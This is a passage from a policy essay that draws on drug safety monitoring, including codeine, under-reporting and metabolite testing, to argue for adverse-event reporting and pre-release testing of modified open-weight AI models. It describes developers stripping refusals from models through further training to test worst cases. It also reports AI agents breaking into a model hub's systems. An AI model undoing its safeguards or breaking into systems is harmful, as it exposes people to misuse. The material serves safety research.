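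In March 2014, after sales had stopped, FDA withdrew 54 approvals with their holders' agreement. It had not heard from the holders of three others, all for generic products that it believed were already off the market, so it published a notice offering them a hearing. FDA could do this because it had a list of every approved version and a company responsible for each. Nobody has a complete list of the derivatives of an open-weight model.

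### Codeine and the people who convert it fastest

Codeine is a weak painkiller until the liver turns some of it into morphine. The enzyme CYP2D6 carries out this conversion, and some people inherit a more active form of it. These ultra-rapid metabolisers convert codeine to morphine faster and more completely than other people, and too much morphine can stop a person breathing. FDA (2012) estimated that they generally make up 1 to 7 per cent of a population, but cited a study that found a rate of 29 per cent in an Ethiopian sample.

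A 2007 paper described a child with the genetic variant who stopped breathing after taking codeine. Two more papers, in 2009 and 2012, described four children aged two to five who took normal doses after surgery to remove their tonsils or adenoids. Three died, all with evidence of ultra-rapid metabolism. The fourth, who nearly died, was an "extensive" metaboliser, the normal type. The FDA opened a review in August 2012.

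The FDA searched its database for child deaths and overdoses linked to codeine since 1969. It found 13 cases, including 10 deaths, and most of the children seemed to have received appropriate doses. *Safety review update of codeine use in children* (FDA, 2013) gives the metaboliser type for seven of them: three ultra-rapid, one probably ultra-rapid and three extensive. Doctors had also described all seven cases in journals. The database nearly doubled the number of known cases, but the genetic evidence came from the journal papers.

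In February 2013, FDA announced a boxed warning and a contraindication, which is a formal statement that doctors should not use a drug in certain patients. The contraindication covered every child recovering from tonsil or adenoid surgery. FDA did not recommend routine genetic testing, because some people with the normal enzyme can make as much morphine as ultra-rapid metabolisers do. Many of the children also had sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops during sleep, and this may have made them more sensitive to morphine.

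Britain had asked for a European review in October 2012. The resulting advice also covered adults. According to EMA's *PRAC recommends restricting the use of codeine when used for pain relief* (2013), neither breastfeeding mothers nor known ultra-rapid metabolisers of any age should take codeine.

FDA went further in April 2017 and contraindicated codeine for pain or cough in all children under 12. This time it had searched for serious breathing problems and found 64 cases between 1969 and May 2015, including 24 deaths, 21 of them in children under 12 (FDA, 2017). The second search covered a wider range of harm and three more years, so the rise from 13 cases to 64 does not mean that codeine had become more dangerous.

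Only 10 of the 64 reports gave the child's genetic type. Seven of those 10 children were ultra-rapid metabolisers, a far higher share than in the general population. But doctors are more likely to order the test, and to publish the case, when they suspect the gene. Blood levels are more direct evidence. Fifteen reports included them, and in 13 the level of codeine or morphine was above the normal treatment range.

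The risk of codeine to a child with the gene is also hard to estimate. About 1.7 million American children received a codeine prescription in 2011. If 1 to 7 per cent of them were ultra-rapid metabolisers, that is roughly 17,000 to 119,000 children in one year. FDA received reports of 10 deaths over four decades. Either most of these children came to no serious harm, perhaps because the gene is deadly only in combination with something like sleep apnoea, or many deaths went unreported, or both.

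The same codeine was more dangerous for some children than for others because their bodies processed it differently. Doctors could not reliably identify the vulnerable children beforehand, so the FDA restricted the drug for all of them. Similarly, testing only the released version of an open-weight model will miss harms that depend on how a particular user changes it.

### A warning based partly on a false case

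FDA's 2017 announcement also advised women not to breastfeed while taking codeine, citing reports of very sleepy babies and one death. Gideon Koren, a pharmacologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and colleagues had reported the death in *The Lancet* in 2006. The mother had taken codeine after the birth, and Koren argued that she was a rapid metaboliser whose milk had poisoned her son with morphine.

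Other toxicologists doubted this from the start, and in 2008 a group questioned whether milk could carry a fatal dose. According to *Codeine and Metabolite Concentrations in the Breastfed Neonate*, earlier research had found at most 2.2 micrograms of morphine per litre in the blood of breastfed newborns whose mothers took codeine. The Toronto baby's blood had 70 micrograms per litre, along with about 100 times as much codeine as milk could explain. A fast enzyme in the mother could not account for the excess codeine, since it would leave less codeine in her body.

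In *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding*, Zipursky and Juurlink (2020) traced major health agencies' warnings largely to this one case. They argued that doctors had responded to the warnings by giving new mothers stronger opioids with more potential for abuse. Two Canadian journals retracted related articles by Koren, but *The Lancet* referred the complaint to the hospital, which called it a scientific disagreement, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026).

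The journal finally retracted the report on 19 November 2026. Parvaz Madadi, a former student of Koren's, had reviewed old emails and asked for the retraction, according to the introduction to Madadi's *Guest post*. An institutional investigation then concluded that the authors had falsified the report by omitting key data, according to Retraction Watch. Another journal has decided to label a later case of opioid harm through breast milk as fictional, according to Medical Brief.

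Koren also co-authored the 2009 paper that helped prompt FDA's review of codeine in children. But the review also drew on reports from doctors elsewhere, high drug levels in children's blood, and a separate survey of doctors that found another death in a confirmed ultra-rapid metaboliser. The breastfeeding warning was based on only one death, so it was much more vulnerable to a single bad report.

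### How many reactions go unreported

Propoxyphene and codeine are unusually well-documented cases. For drugs more generally, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, pooled 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reactions that reached a reporting system with the number that researchers found or estimated by other means. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. For studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

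Analysts cannot correct for this by multiplying every count by the same number. An under-reporting rate of 94 per cent means that about 1 reaction in 17 is reported. But the middle half of the studies found rates from 82 to 98 per cent, which imply multipliers from about 6 to 50. Missing reports can also delay the first alert. If 40 people have a reaction and 94 per cent of cases go unreported, regulators will probably receive two or three reports, and a common screening rule requires at least three. The review is now 20 years old, and online forms may have made reporting easier since.

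Case reports still lead to action surprisingly often. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016) covered products withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013. Case reports were the supporting evidence for 72 per cent of them. Propoxyphene was therefore not typical, because its withdrawal rested on forensic records in Europe and on a trial in the United States. Regulators often remove a drug before anyone has established exactly how dangerous it is.

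Withdrawals are also often slow. The median gap between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of products it was 15 years or more. The gap did not consistently shrink over the decades. Countries also frequently disagreed, with 39 per cent of the products withdrawn in only one country and about 9 per cent withdrawn worldwide.

Most safety problems lead to a warning rather than a withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had needed at least one significant safety action. The 123 actions were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

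Each action means that somebody found a problem after approval, so the 32 per cent is not the monitoring system's failure rate, and a better system might produce a higher figure. The figure also excludes harms that nobody has noticed. It suggests that FDA's approval trials regularly miss important risks. In the same study, these later actions were more common for products that FDA had approved close to its deadline.

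Required studies are supposed to settle what reports leave uncertain. Xanodyne's trial did so within about 16 months of FDA's demand, but many companies are slower. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Woloshin and colleagues checked 614 studies that companies owed FDA for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years after approval, the companies had completed just over half of them and had not started about a fifth.

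## The case for an adverse-event reporting system for modified models

Drug regulators work from reports that are incomplete and often late, but AI regulators have even less information. Several groups of researchers want to collect reports of harm from AI systems in use. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by four Stanford University researchers including Gailmard and Spence, makes one of the most detailed arguments for doing so. The paper is about AI in general, but much of its reasoning applies to derivatives.

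### Why testing before release is not enough

Many AI risks depend on how and where people use a model. Developers can at least try to test for the uncertainties they know about, such as how a general-purpose model will behave in a hospital, but they can't write a test for an ability or a use that nobody has thought of.

Gailmard and colleagues add that the people who fine-tune models, and may cause harm without meaning to, are too numerous and varied for a regulator to supervise individually. With a reporting system, the regulator would learn of harms as they occurred, so it would not have to inspect everyone who fine-tunes a model or predict what might go wrong.

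The second part of the argument is that companies know far more than regulators about what their products do. When companies describe their own risks in periodic filings, they choose what to mention. With an adverse-event system, they would have to report an adverse event whether or not they considered the product risky.

The developer of a parent model may know as little about its derivatives as the regulator does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people download the weights, the developer has no central point from which to see what they do with them. Reports from users would therefore inform the developer as well as the regulator.

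Reporting also looks cheaper than licensing or auditing, which need expert staff from the start. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in a single AI developer, Anthropic. But reporting can still be expensive. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, expects mandatory cyberattack reporting to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

Three of the four researchers also wrote a shorter brief, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025). They write that reporting would help regulators move "from guessing about potential risks to understanding what is happening".

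Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for a reporting system. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. The public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Those incidents involved developers' own models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) are more worried by a University of Toronto experiment, in which researchers showed in June that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, no AI company would have records of its activity to disclose.

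### Six design choices

Gailmard and colleagues list six things that the designers of any reporting system must specify. They also draw lessons from 11 existing systems, in areas including medicines, aviation, road vehicles and computer security.

| Choice | What Gailmard and colleagues suggest or cite |
|---|---|
| Which events to report | At first only severe ones, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches |
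| What to report, and how | Clear criteria and simple online forms, using existing systems where possible; a failure in an AI medical device would go to FDA |
| Who reports | Core developers must report; users and firms that build on a model may |
| How soon | No single deadline; their examples include one day for self-driving car crashes and 72 hours for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
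| Who receives the information | A central office, which passes reports to the relevant agencies and publishes anonymised data |
| Penalties and protections | Protection for people who report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent |

The proposal would keep mandatory reporting narrow because broad criteria would overwhelm the agency with minor reports. Voluntary reports would cover less severe harms, and the agency could widen the mandatory criteria as it learned more.

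If this plan applied to derivatives, the parent's developer would have to report severe events, but a person who fine-tuned the model and uploaded the result probably would not. The protections might encourage some uploaders to report anyway. Pilots who report their own safety lapses to a confidential US aviation system get some immunity from penalties such as licence suspension. A similar offer might persuade a hobbyist who discovered that a fine-tune gave dangerous medical advice, but someone who had removed a model's refusals on purpose would have little reason to report it.

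*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, also recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It is not independent support, because Gailmard, Spence and Ho contributed to both publications.

One of the California proposals that matter for derivatives is to collect figures from the companies that distribute models as well as from those that develop them. Hubs could publish the number of downloads, and companies that run models for others could publish the number of users or queries. This would give regulators at least a rough measure of exposure.

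The other proposal, from Bommasani and colleagues, would exempt developers from mandatory reporting if they test a model well enough before release and publish a summary. It is less suitable because those tests would miss any harm that somebody else later introduced in a derivative.

### Algorithmovigilance in hospitals

Health care researchers already have a word for this kind of monitoring, "algorithmovigilance", which Embi coined in 2021. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* defines it as organised methods for monitoring AI-driven health care for effectiveness and equity.

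Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, consider which drug-safety methods hospitals could adapt. In a summary of the paper, Balendran lists five principles:

- continue to evaluate an AI system after its approval
- report individual incidents
- describe incidents in standard terms, so that analysts can detect patterns
- assess whether the AI system was responsible
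- tell patients and health professionals about known and newly discovered problems

These principles can work for a derivative if a company sells it as a product. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to take medical notes and sells it to a hospital, and the notes sometimes contain the wrong dose. The hospital knows which product it bought and whom to contact. If it wrote a monitoring plan beforehand, it also knows what error rate to expect, who has to investigate and when to stop using the product. The company can restore an earlier version and tell the parent model's developer what happened.

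### Making sense of the reports

Most public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so it is hard to tell whether a count is rising because each use of AI has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. Several proposals from 2026 try to separate these explanations.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the way health agencies track outbreaks. They assign each class of incident to one of six phases:

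1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning that incidents have settled at a high level
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

A class can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. A different response may suit each phase, from watching for early warnings to mandatory reports and audits.

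Abraham and colleagues found the phase by correcting the counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. For self-driving cars, they could measure exposure in miles driven, because companies report mileage to the state of California. For deepfakes, they used the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and assumed that a star lost half its value every two years. Stars are a weak measure of exposure because they are more like bookmarks than records of use. In both cases, the researchers concluded that statistics could inform but not replace a panel of experts.

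*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method. The analyst first writes a precise question, such as "Among teenagers' conversations with refusal-removed models, in how many per year does the model encourage self-harm?" The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) separately for two periods and compares the rates of harm (H / E).

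| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If harmful conversations rise from 10 to 30 while total conversations double from 100,000 to 200,000, the rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 and the trend is escalating. If they rise only to 15, the rate falls to 0.75 per 10,000 and the trend is mitigating, even though the count has gone up.

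This works only if the estimates are accurate. Mengesha and colleagues give each one an uncertainty factor, u, so that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The change in the rate depends on estimates of harm and exposure in both periods. If the errors in these four estimates are independent and all have the same u, the uncertainty factor for the change is u².

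With u = 2, the change in the first example could be anything from 1.5 / 4 to 1.5 × 4, so the rate might have fallen by more than half or risen sixfold. Mengesha and colleagues accept "unclassifiable" as a result, and it may be the only justified result for many derivatives.

Their own test case shows how much a few records can change an estimate of harm. They searched a public database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with an estimated two instances of harm, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 concerned individual cases and three reported safety tests. The other three were broader accounts, including an OpenAI statement about its users, and probably produced most of the increase.

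Better reporting forms would improve the data that analysts receive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) provides a common template in which reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters can send the basic facts first and add the rest later under the same reference number.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone affected by a particular AI system could report what happened. An administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator.

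Complaints on Twitter served as a rough form of adverse-event reporting before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025. Dai and colleagues note that the model's flattery was unusually easy to share because it was often funny. A fault that harmed a small group less visibly might never have attracted enough attention.

Nearly all these proposals assume a known product with a known provider. Sidhu and colleagues' template requires a model name and version, and Dai and colleagues' reports all concern one specified system. Neither requirement is easy to meet for a file that an anonymous account has altered and renamed. Of the 11 AI developers whose published safety policies Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly included some form of downstream attribution, such as a watermark that links an output to the model that produced it.

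### A report about a derivative

An example shows what else a report would need. Suppose a small company runs a homework app on a model it downloaded from a hub. The uploader made the model by fine-tuning an open-weight parent on school lessons. A 14-year-old asks the app how to lose weight quickly, follows the extreme diet it recommends and ends up in hospital. Her father reports the incident.

| Field | Entry | Who could fill it in |
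|---|---|---|
| Harm | Dangerous diet advice; user aged 14 admitted to hospital | The girl, her father or her doctor |
| File hash | A code calculated from the contents of the model file | The app company or the hub |
| Declared parent | Name and version of the original open-weight model | The uploader, usually on the model's page |
| Kind of modification | Fine-tuning on school lessons | The uploader |
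| Where obtained | Name of the hub and account, and date of download | The app company |
| Settings | The app's standing instructions to the model, safety filters and degree of randomness | The app company |

Sidhu and colleagues' template covers the harm and the settings, but has no fields for the other four items.

The file hash serves the same purpose as a lot number on a medicine. Identical copies of a file have the same hash, even if people rename them, but almost any change to the contents produces a different one. The hash is therefore bad for finding modified versions of a model, such as a compressed version that might behave almost identically.

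The declared parent matters because it lets analysts group reports about related models. If 40 derivatives of one parent each prompted a single report of dangerous diet advice, none would meet the minimum of three reports that drug regulators often use, but an analyst who grouped them by parent would have 40 reports to examine. Grouping by uploader or by training data might reveal a problem that one person's modification had introduced.

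The father probably knows only the harm and the name of the app. That should be enough for an initial report, just as a drug report can be valid with very little detail. The app company could then add the model's hash, source and settings. Without the company's help, investigators might never find out which model was involved.

A central office like the one Gailmard and colleagues propose could receive the report and send copies to the hub, the parent model's developer and any regulator responsible for children's products. The developer could ask the parent model the same question under the same settings. If the parent gave equally dangerous advice, the modified model probably inherited the harm. If the parent gave milder advice, the fine-tuning may have amplified the harm, and if it gave safe advice, the fine-tuning may have introduced it. The developer would have to repeat the question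 many times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

No such office exists in the United States. In October 2026, a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report incidents to the federal government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A process for labs might not cover the homework company and almost certainly would not cover the uploader. Existing legal duties also apply mainly to larger developers and severe events.

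The form works much less well when the user intends harm. If a fraudster runs a model with its refusals removed at home and uses it to write a convincing email, the victim sees only the email, so they could describe the loss but not fill in any other field. Whether enough people would report harms at all is a separate question.

### Reporting a flaw before anyone is hurt

An adverse-event report is normally made after someone has been harmed. Software companies also use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which can start earlier. A researcher who finds a security hole tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes the details.

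Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want to extend coordinated disclosure to AI. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, so it could include bias as well as security problems. Developers would publish that purpose and those limits in more detail. Automated checks would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

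One bad answer is often not enough to establish a flaw, because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is far less useful than a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter.

One reason adverse-event reporting suits derivatives is that a downloaded file stays the same, so anyone who has its hash and the settings can repeat the test. When a company changes a model on its own servers, outsiders may be unable to reproduce an earlier problem.

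Software flaw-reporting practices suit modified models badly in some respects. Software researchers can look up affected products by standard names, but Cattell and colleagues found no equivalent system for AI. A flaw in a popular parent model might affect thousands of derivatives, each with a different person to notify. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a newer system that uses machine-readable flaw reports, also warns that coordination becomes harder when a flaw affects several AI systems at once.

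The definition of a flaw also limits what flaw disclosure can cover. If someone uploads a model whose stated purpose is to answer every request, a dangerous answer is what the uploader intended, so it would not count as a flaw, although it could still lead to an adverse event. Flaw disclosure therefore works best for accidental harms in derivatives whose makers want to fix them, and regulators would still need adverse-event reports for the rest.

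### Why poor reports can still be useful

Critics can fairly object that reports about AI would be poor data, because many would be incomplete, some would be wrong, and many harms would go unreported. Gailmard and colleagues accept that regulators cannot judge the size of a risk from reports unless they also know how much people use a model.

The usual reply is that drug and vaccine reports have the same weaknesses and still give investigators useful leads. Dai and colleagues cite the US vaccine reporting system. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think an earlier breakdown by age and sex would have identified this group sooner.

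Gailmard and colleagues give the example of RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators. Its investigators followed up individual cases and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed. Some findings led to label changes. Case reports also supported most of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed.

The reply is convincing for harms that investigators can connect to a particular model. Even a sparse drug report includes a suspected medicine, so analysts can group cases. The father in the example can name an app, and the company behind it can identify the file. The fraud victim cannot name anything, so a thousand similar reports would show that fraud was increasing but not which derivative, if any, was responsible.

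For cases like that, investigators need sources that do not depend on the victim. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that developers monitor derivatives on public hubs, look for patterns of abuse on similar models that companies run themselves, and share early warnings. These methods can reveal a type of misuse before anyone reports it, but they do not show what people do with a model after downloading it.

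## The case for testing likely modifications before release

A developer that receives a report about a harmful derivative may be able to do very little. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to control access, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Some researchers and developers therefore want most of the safety work done before release, and want it to cover the versions that other people are likely to make. Drug companies already do something similar when they test metabolites, the substances the body produces as it breaks down a drug.

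### Which metabolites need their own tests

Companies test a new drug on animals before giving it to large numbers of people. They usually measure how much of the drug itself is in the animals' blood and compare that with the amount in people's blood. This comparison works if at least one of the animal species turns the drug into the same metabolites as people do, in similar amounts. If people make far more of a metabolite than any of the animals did, the animal tests provide little evidence about whether that metabolite is safe.

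FDA's *Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites* (2020) calls such a substance a disproportionate metabolite. It can raise a safety concern if it makes up more than 10 per cent of total drug-related exposure once levels in the blood are steady. "Exposure" here means how much of a substance is in the blood over time, not how many people use a product.

FDA took this threshold from ICH guidance. Its earlier guidance compared the metabolite with the parent drug alone, which could make a minor metabolite look significant when the body converts nearly all of the drug. Suppose the parent drug accounts for 4 per cent of total exposure and one metabolite for 1 per cent. The metabolite amounts to 25 per cent of the parent drug, so it exceeds the old threshold but not the new one.

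A metabolite above 10 per cent does not always need a new study. The company works through three questions:

1. Is there more of the metabolite in people's blood than in the blood of any test animal? If not, the existing animal tests cover it.
2. Does it make up more than 10 per cent of the total? If not, it normally needs no further tests.
3. Did any of the animals, perhaps at a high dose, have nearly as much of it in their blood as people do? If so, the existing tests cover it after all.

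If the animals tested don't make enough of the metabolite, the company can look for another species that does. Otherwise, it can manufacture the metabolite and give it to animals directly. The FDA wants the results before large clinical trials begin.

In one of the FDA's examples, a metabolite made up up to 50 per cent of the exposure in people, but only 15 per cent in dogs, 10 per cent in mice and a trace in rats. The parent drug had caused no significant harm in any species, and nothing in the metabolite's structure suggested it would be harmful. When researchers gave the metabolite itself to dogs, it damaged the heart in every dog at every dose. In another example, a metabolite damaged genetic material in laboratory tests that the parent drug had passed.

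### How companies find and measure them

The search starts in the laboratory, where researchers mix the drug with liver cells from people and animals and see what products form. They identify the products with mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by mass. *A Unique Automation Platform for Measuring Low Level Radioactivity* explains that these early results are only roughly quantitative because they depend on how strongly the instrument responds to each substance.

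To measure the amount of each metabolite accurately, companies make a batch of the drug in which some carbon atoms are radioactive carbon-14, give it to a few volunteers, and collect blood, urine and faeces. Researchers then separate the substances in each sample and measure the radioactivity of each one. A metabolite that keeps the carbon-14 gives off the same radiation whatever its structure, so the radioactivity shows how much of it there is.

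*Nonclinical and clinical characterization of the absorption, metabolism, and excretion of islatravir* describes such a study of an HIV drug. Six healthy men each took one dose, and over the next two weeks the researchers recovered 97.7 per cent of the radioactivity, so they probably didn't miss an abundant metabolite. Islatravir itself made up 58 per cent of the radioactivity in the men's plasma, and one metabolite made up 31 per cent. Researchers would need to compare the level of a metabolite that common with its level in test animals.

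Researchers often look well below the 10 per cent threshold. In *A phase 1 open label study to assess the human mass balance*, researchers studying the antifungal drug fosmanogepix tried to identify every substance that accounted for more than 2 per cent of the radioactivity in plasma. They also checked plasma from rats, mini-pigs and monkeys for the main human metabolites.

These studies are good at showing how most people's bodies process a drug, but they are too small to reliably include people who process it unusually. If 1 to 7 per cent of a population converts codeine to morphine unusually fast, a study of six people has only a 6 to 35 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

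### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The closest AI equivalent is for a developer to modify its own model as a hostile user might, then test the result before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe only the model as released, and an attacker can train the refusals away.

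The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then changed the model in two ways. One was to remove refusals through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model during training for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

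The team also tried to make the model more capable in two dangerous fields. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and solve specialist problems. For cybersecurity, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High.

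The training greatly improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. Even so, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four in-house tests, by one point. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

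The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving them below o3's. In simulated computer networks, which require a series of steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

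OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other open-weight models without any, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with those models. This strengthens their finding that gpt-oss's lead was small. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small and their tools were simple. They acknowledge that an attacker might get further by adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

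They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new release were 3 per cent more capable than the best model already available, each would look like a small step, but ten in a row would add up to a 34 per cent increase. A developer therefore also has to ask whether a model is too dangerous in absolute terms.

### How many developers run such tests

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation.

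| Safeguard | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing deliberately modified versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist modification | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing derivatives | 0 of 10 |

The six reports that mention data selection vary in detail from a sentence or two to a whole section. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Among the reports for those models, only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mention any of these safeguards, and both mention only data selection. Developers may have done work that they didn't write up, so these figures only measure disclosure. But if a developer doesn't publish its tests, nobody outside the company can check them.

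A later, larger review found much the same. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which do not account for the additional risks of open weights. The paper proposes four practices for testing open-weight models and checks 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

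At least one other developer has since tested modified versions of its models before release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a US company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company first trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, and that these were no more useful for the dangerous tasks it tested than open-weight models people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The company describes removing refusals, but not the specialist training in biology and hacking that OpenAI tried, so its test was probably less demanding than OpenAI's.

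### Judging a model by its possible versions

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, have tried to turn such tests into a general method. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that a developer assess the versions of its model that others might make, including the most dangerous version a well-funded team could produce.

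It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. If two models are equally good at helping someone attack a computer network, the downloadable one is more likely to lead to harm, because nobody can watch for suspicious requests or close accounts.

The people who could misuse an open-weight model range from ordinary users, who run it unmodified, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. According to the framework, these groups affect one another. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a model's safeguards if a skilled team has already done it and uploaded the result. The difficulty of modifying a model therefore protects the public only until someone publishes a modified version.

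The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs in it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with refusals removed or malicious training added | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hubs take further measures | Restricts access or releases in stages |
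| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in biological or cyber risk | Suspends or postpones the release |

This is a stricter test than asking whether the original model behaves well, because a model that refuses every harmful request could still fall in the yellow or red zone. But the framework has no equivalent of the FDA's 10 per cent rule. Developers must make an overall judgement about the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could cope with the harm. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could find reasons to choose green.

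*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of access, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting. It proposes withholding weights where there is a credible threat of misuse.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model could reveal, for example by filtering hazardous documents out of the data before training. Models learn to refuse late in training, and a little further training can undo this. Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to add, because the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

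Several recent experiments support this. In work by O'Brien and others, cited by Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. The models also resisted thousands of steps of later training, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Safeguards that developers add after the main training are much weaker, and outside testers have usually broken even the best of them within several hundred steps of further training.

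OpenAI got less encouraging results when it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. However, halving a dataset doesn't remove all of its dangerous material, and a model can learn a fact from the documents that remain, so the result is weak evidence against more thorough filtering.

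Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines suggests that it may work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking skills are much harder to separate from the skills used in ordinary programming and in defending computer systems. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering does not seem to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse.

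Even a well-filtered model can use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and others found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text. Resistance to thousands of training steps may also be weak protection, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training data may be harder, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

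### Releasing a model in stages

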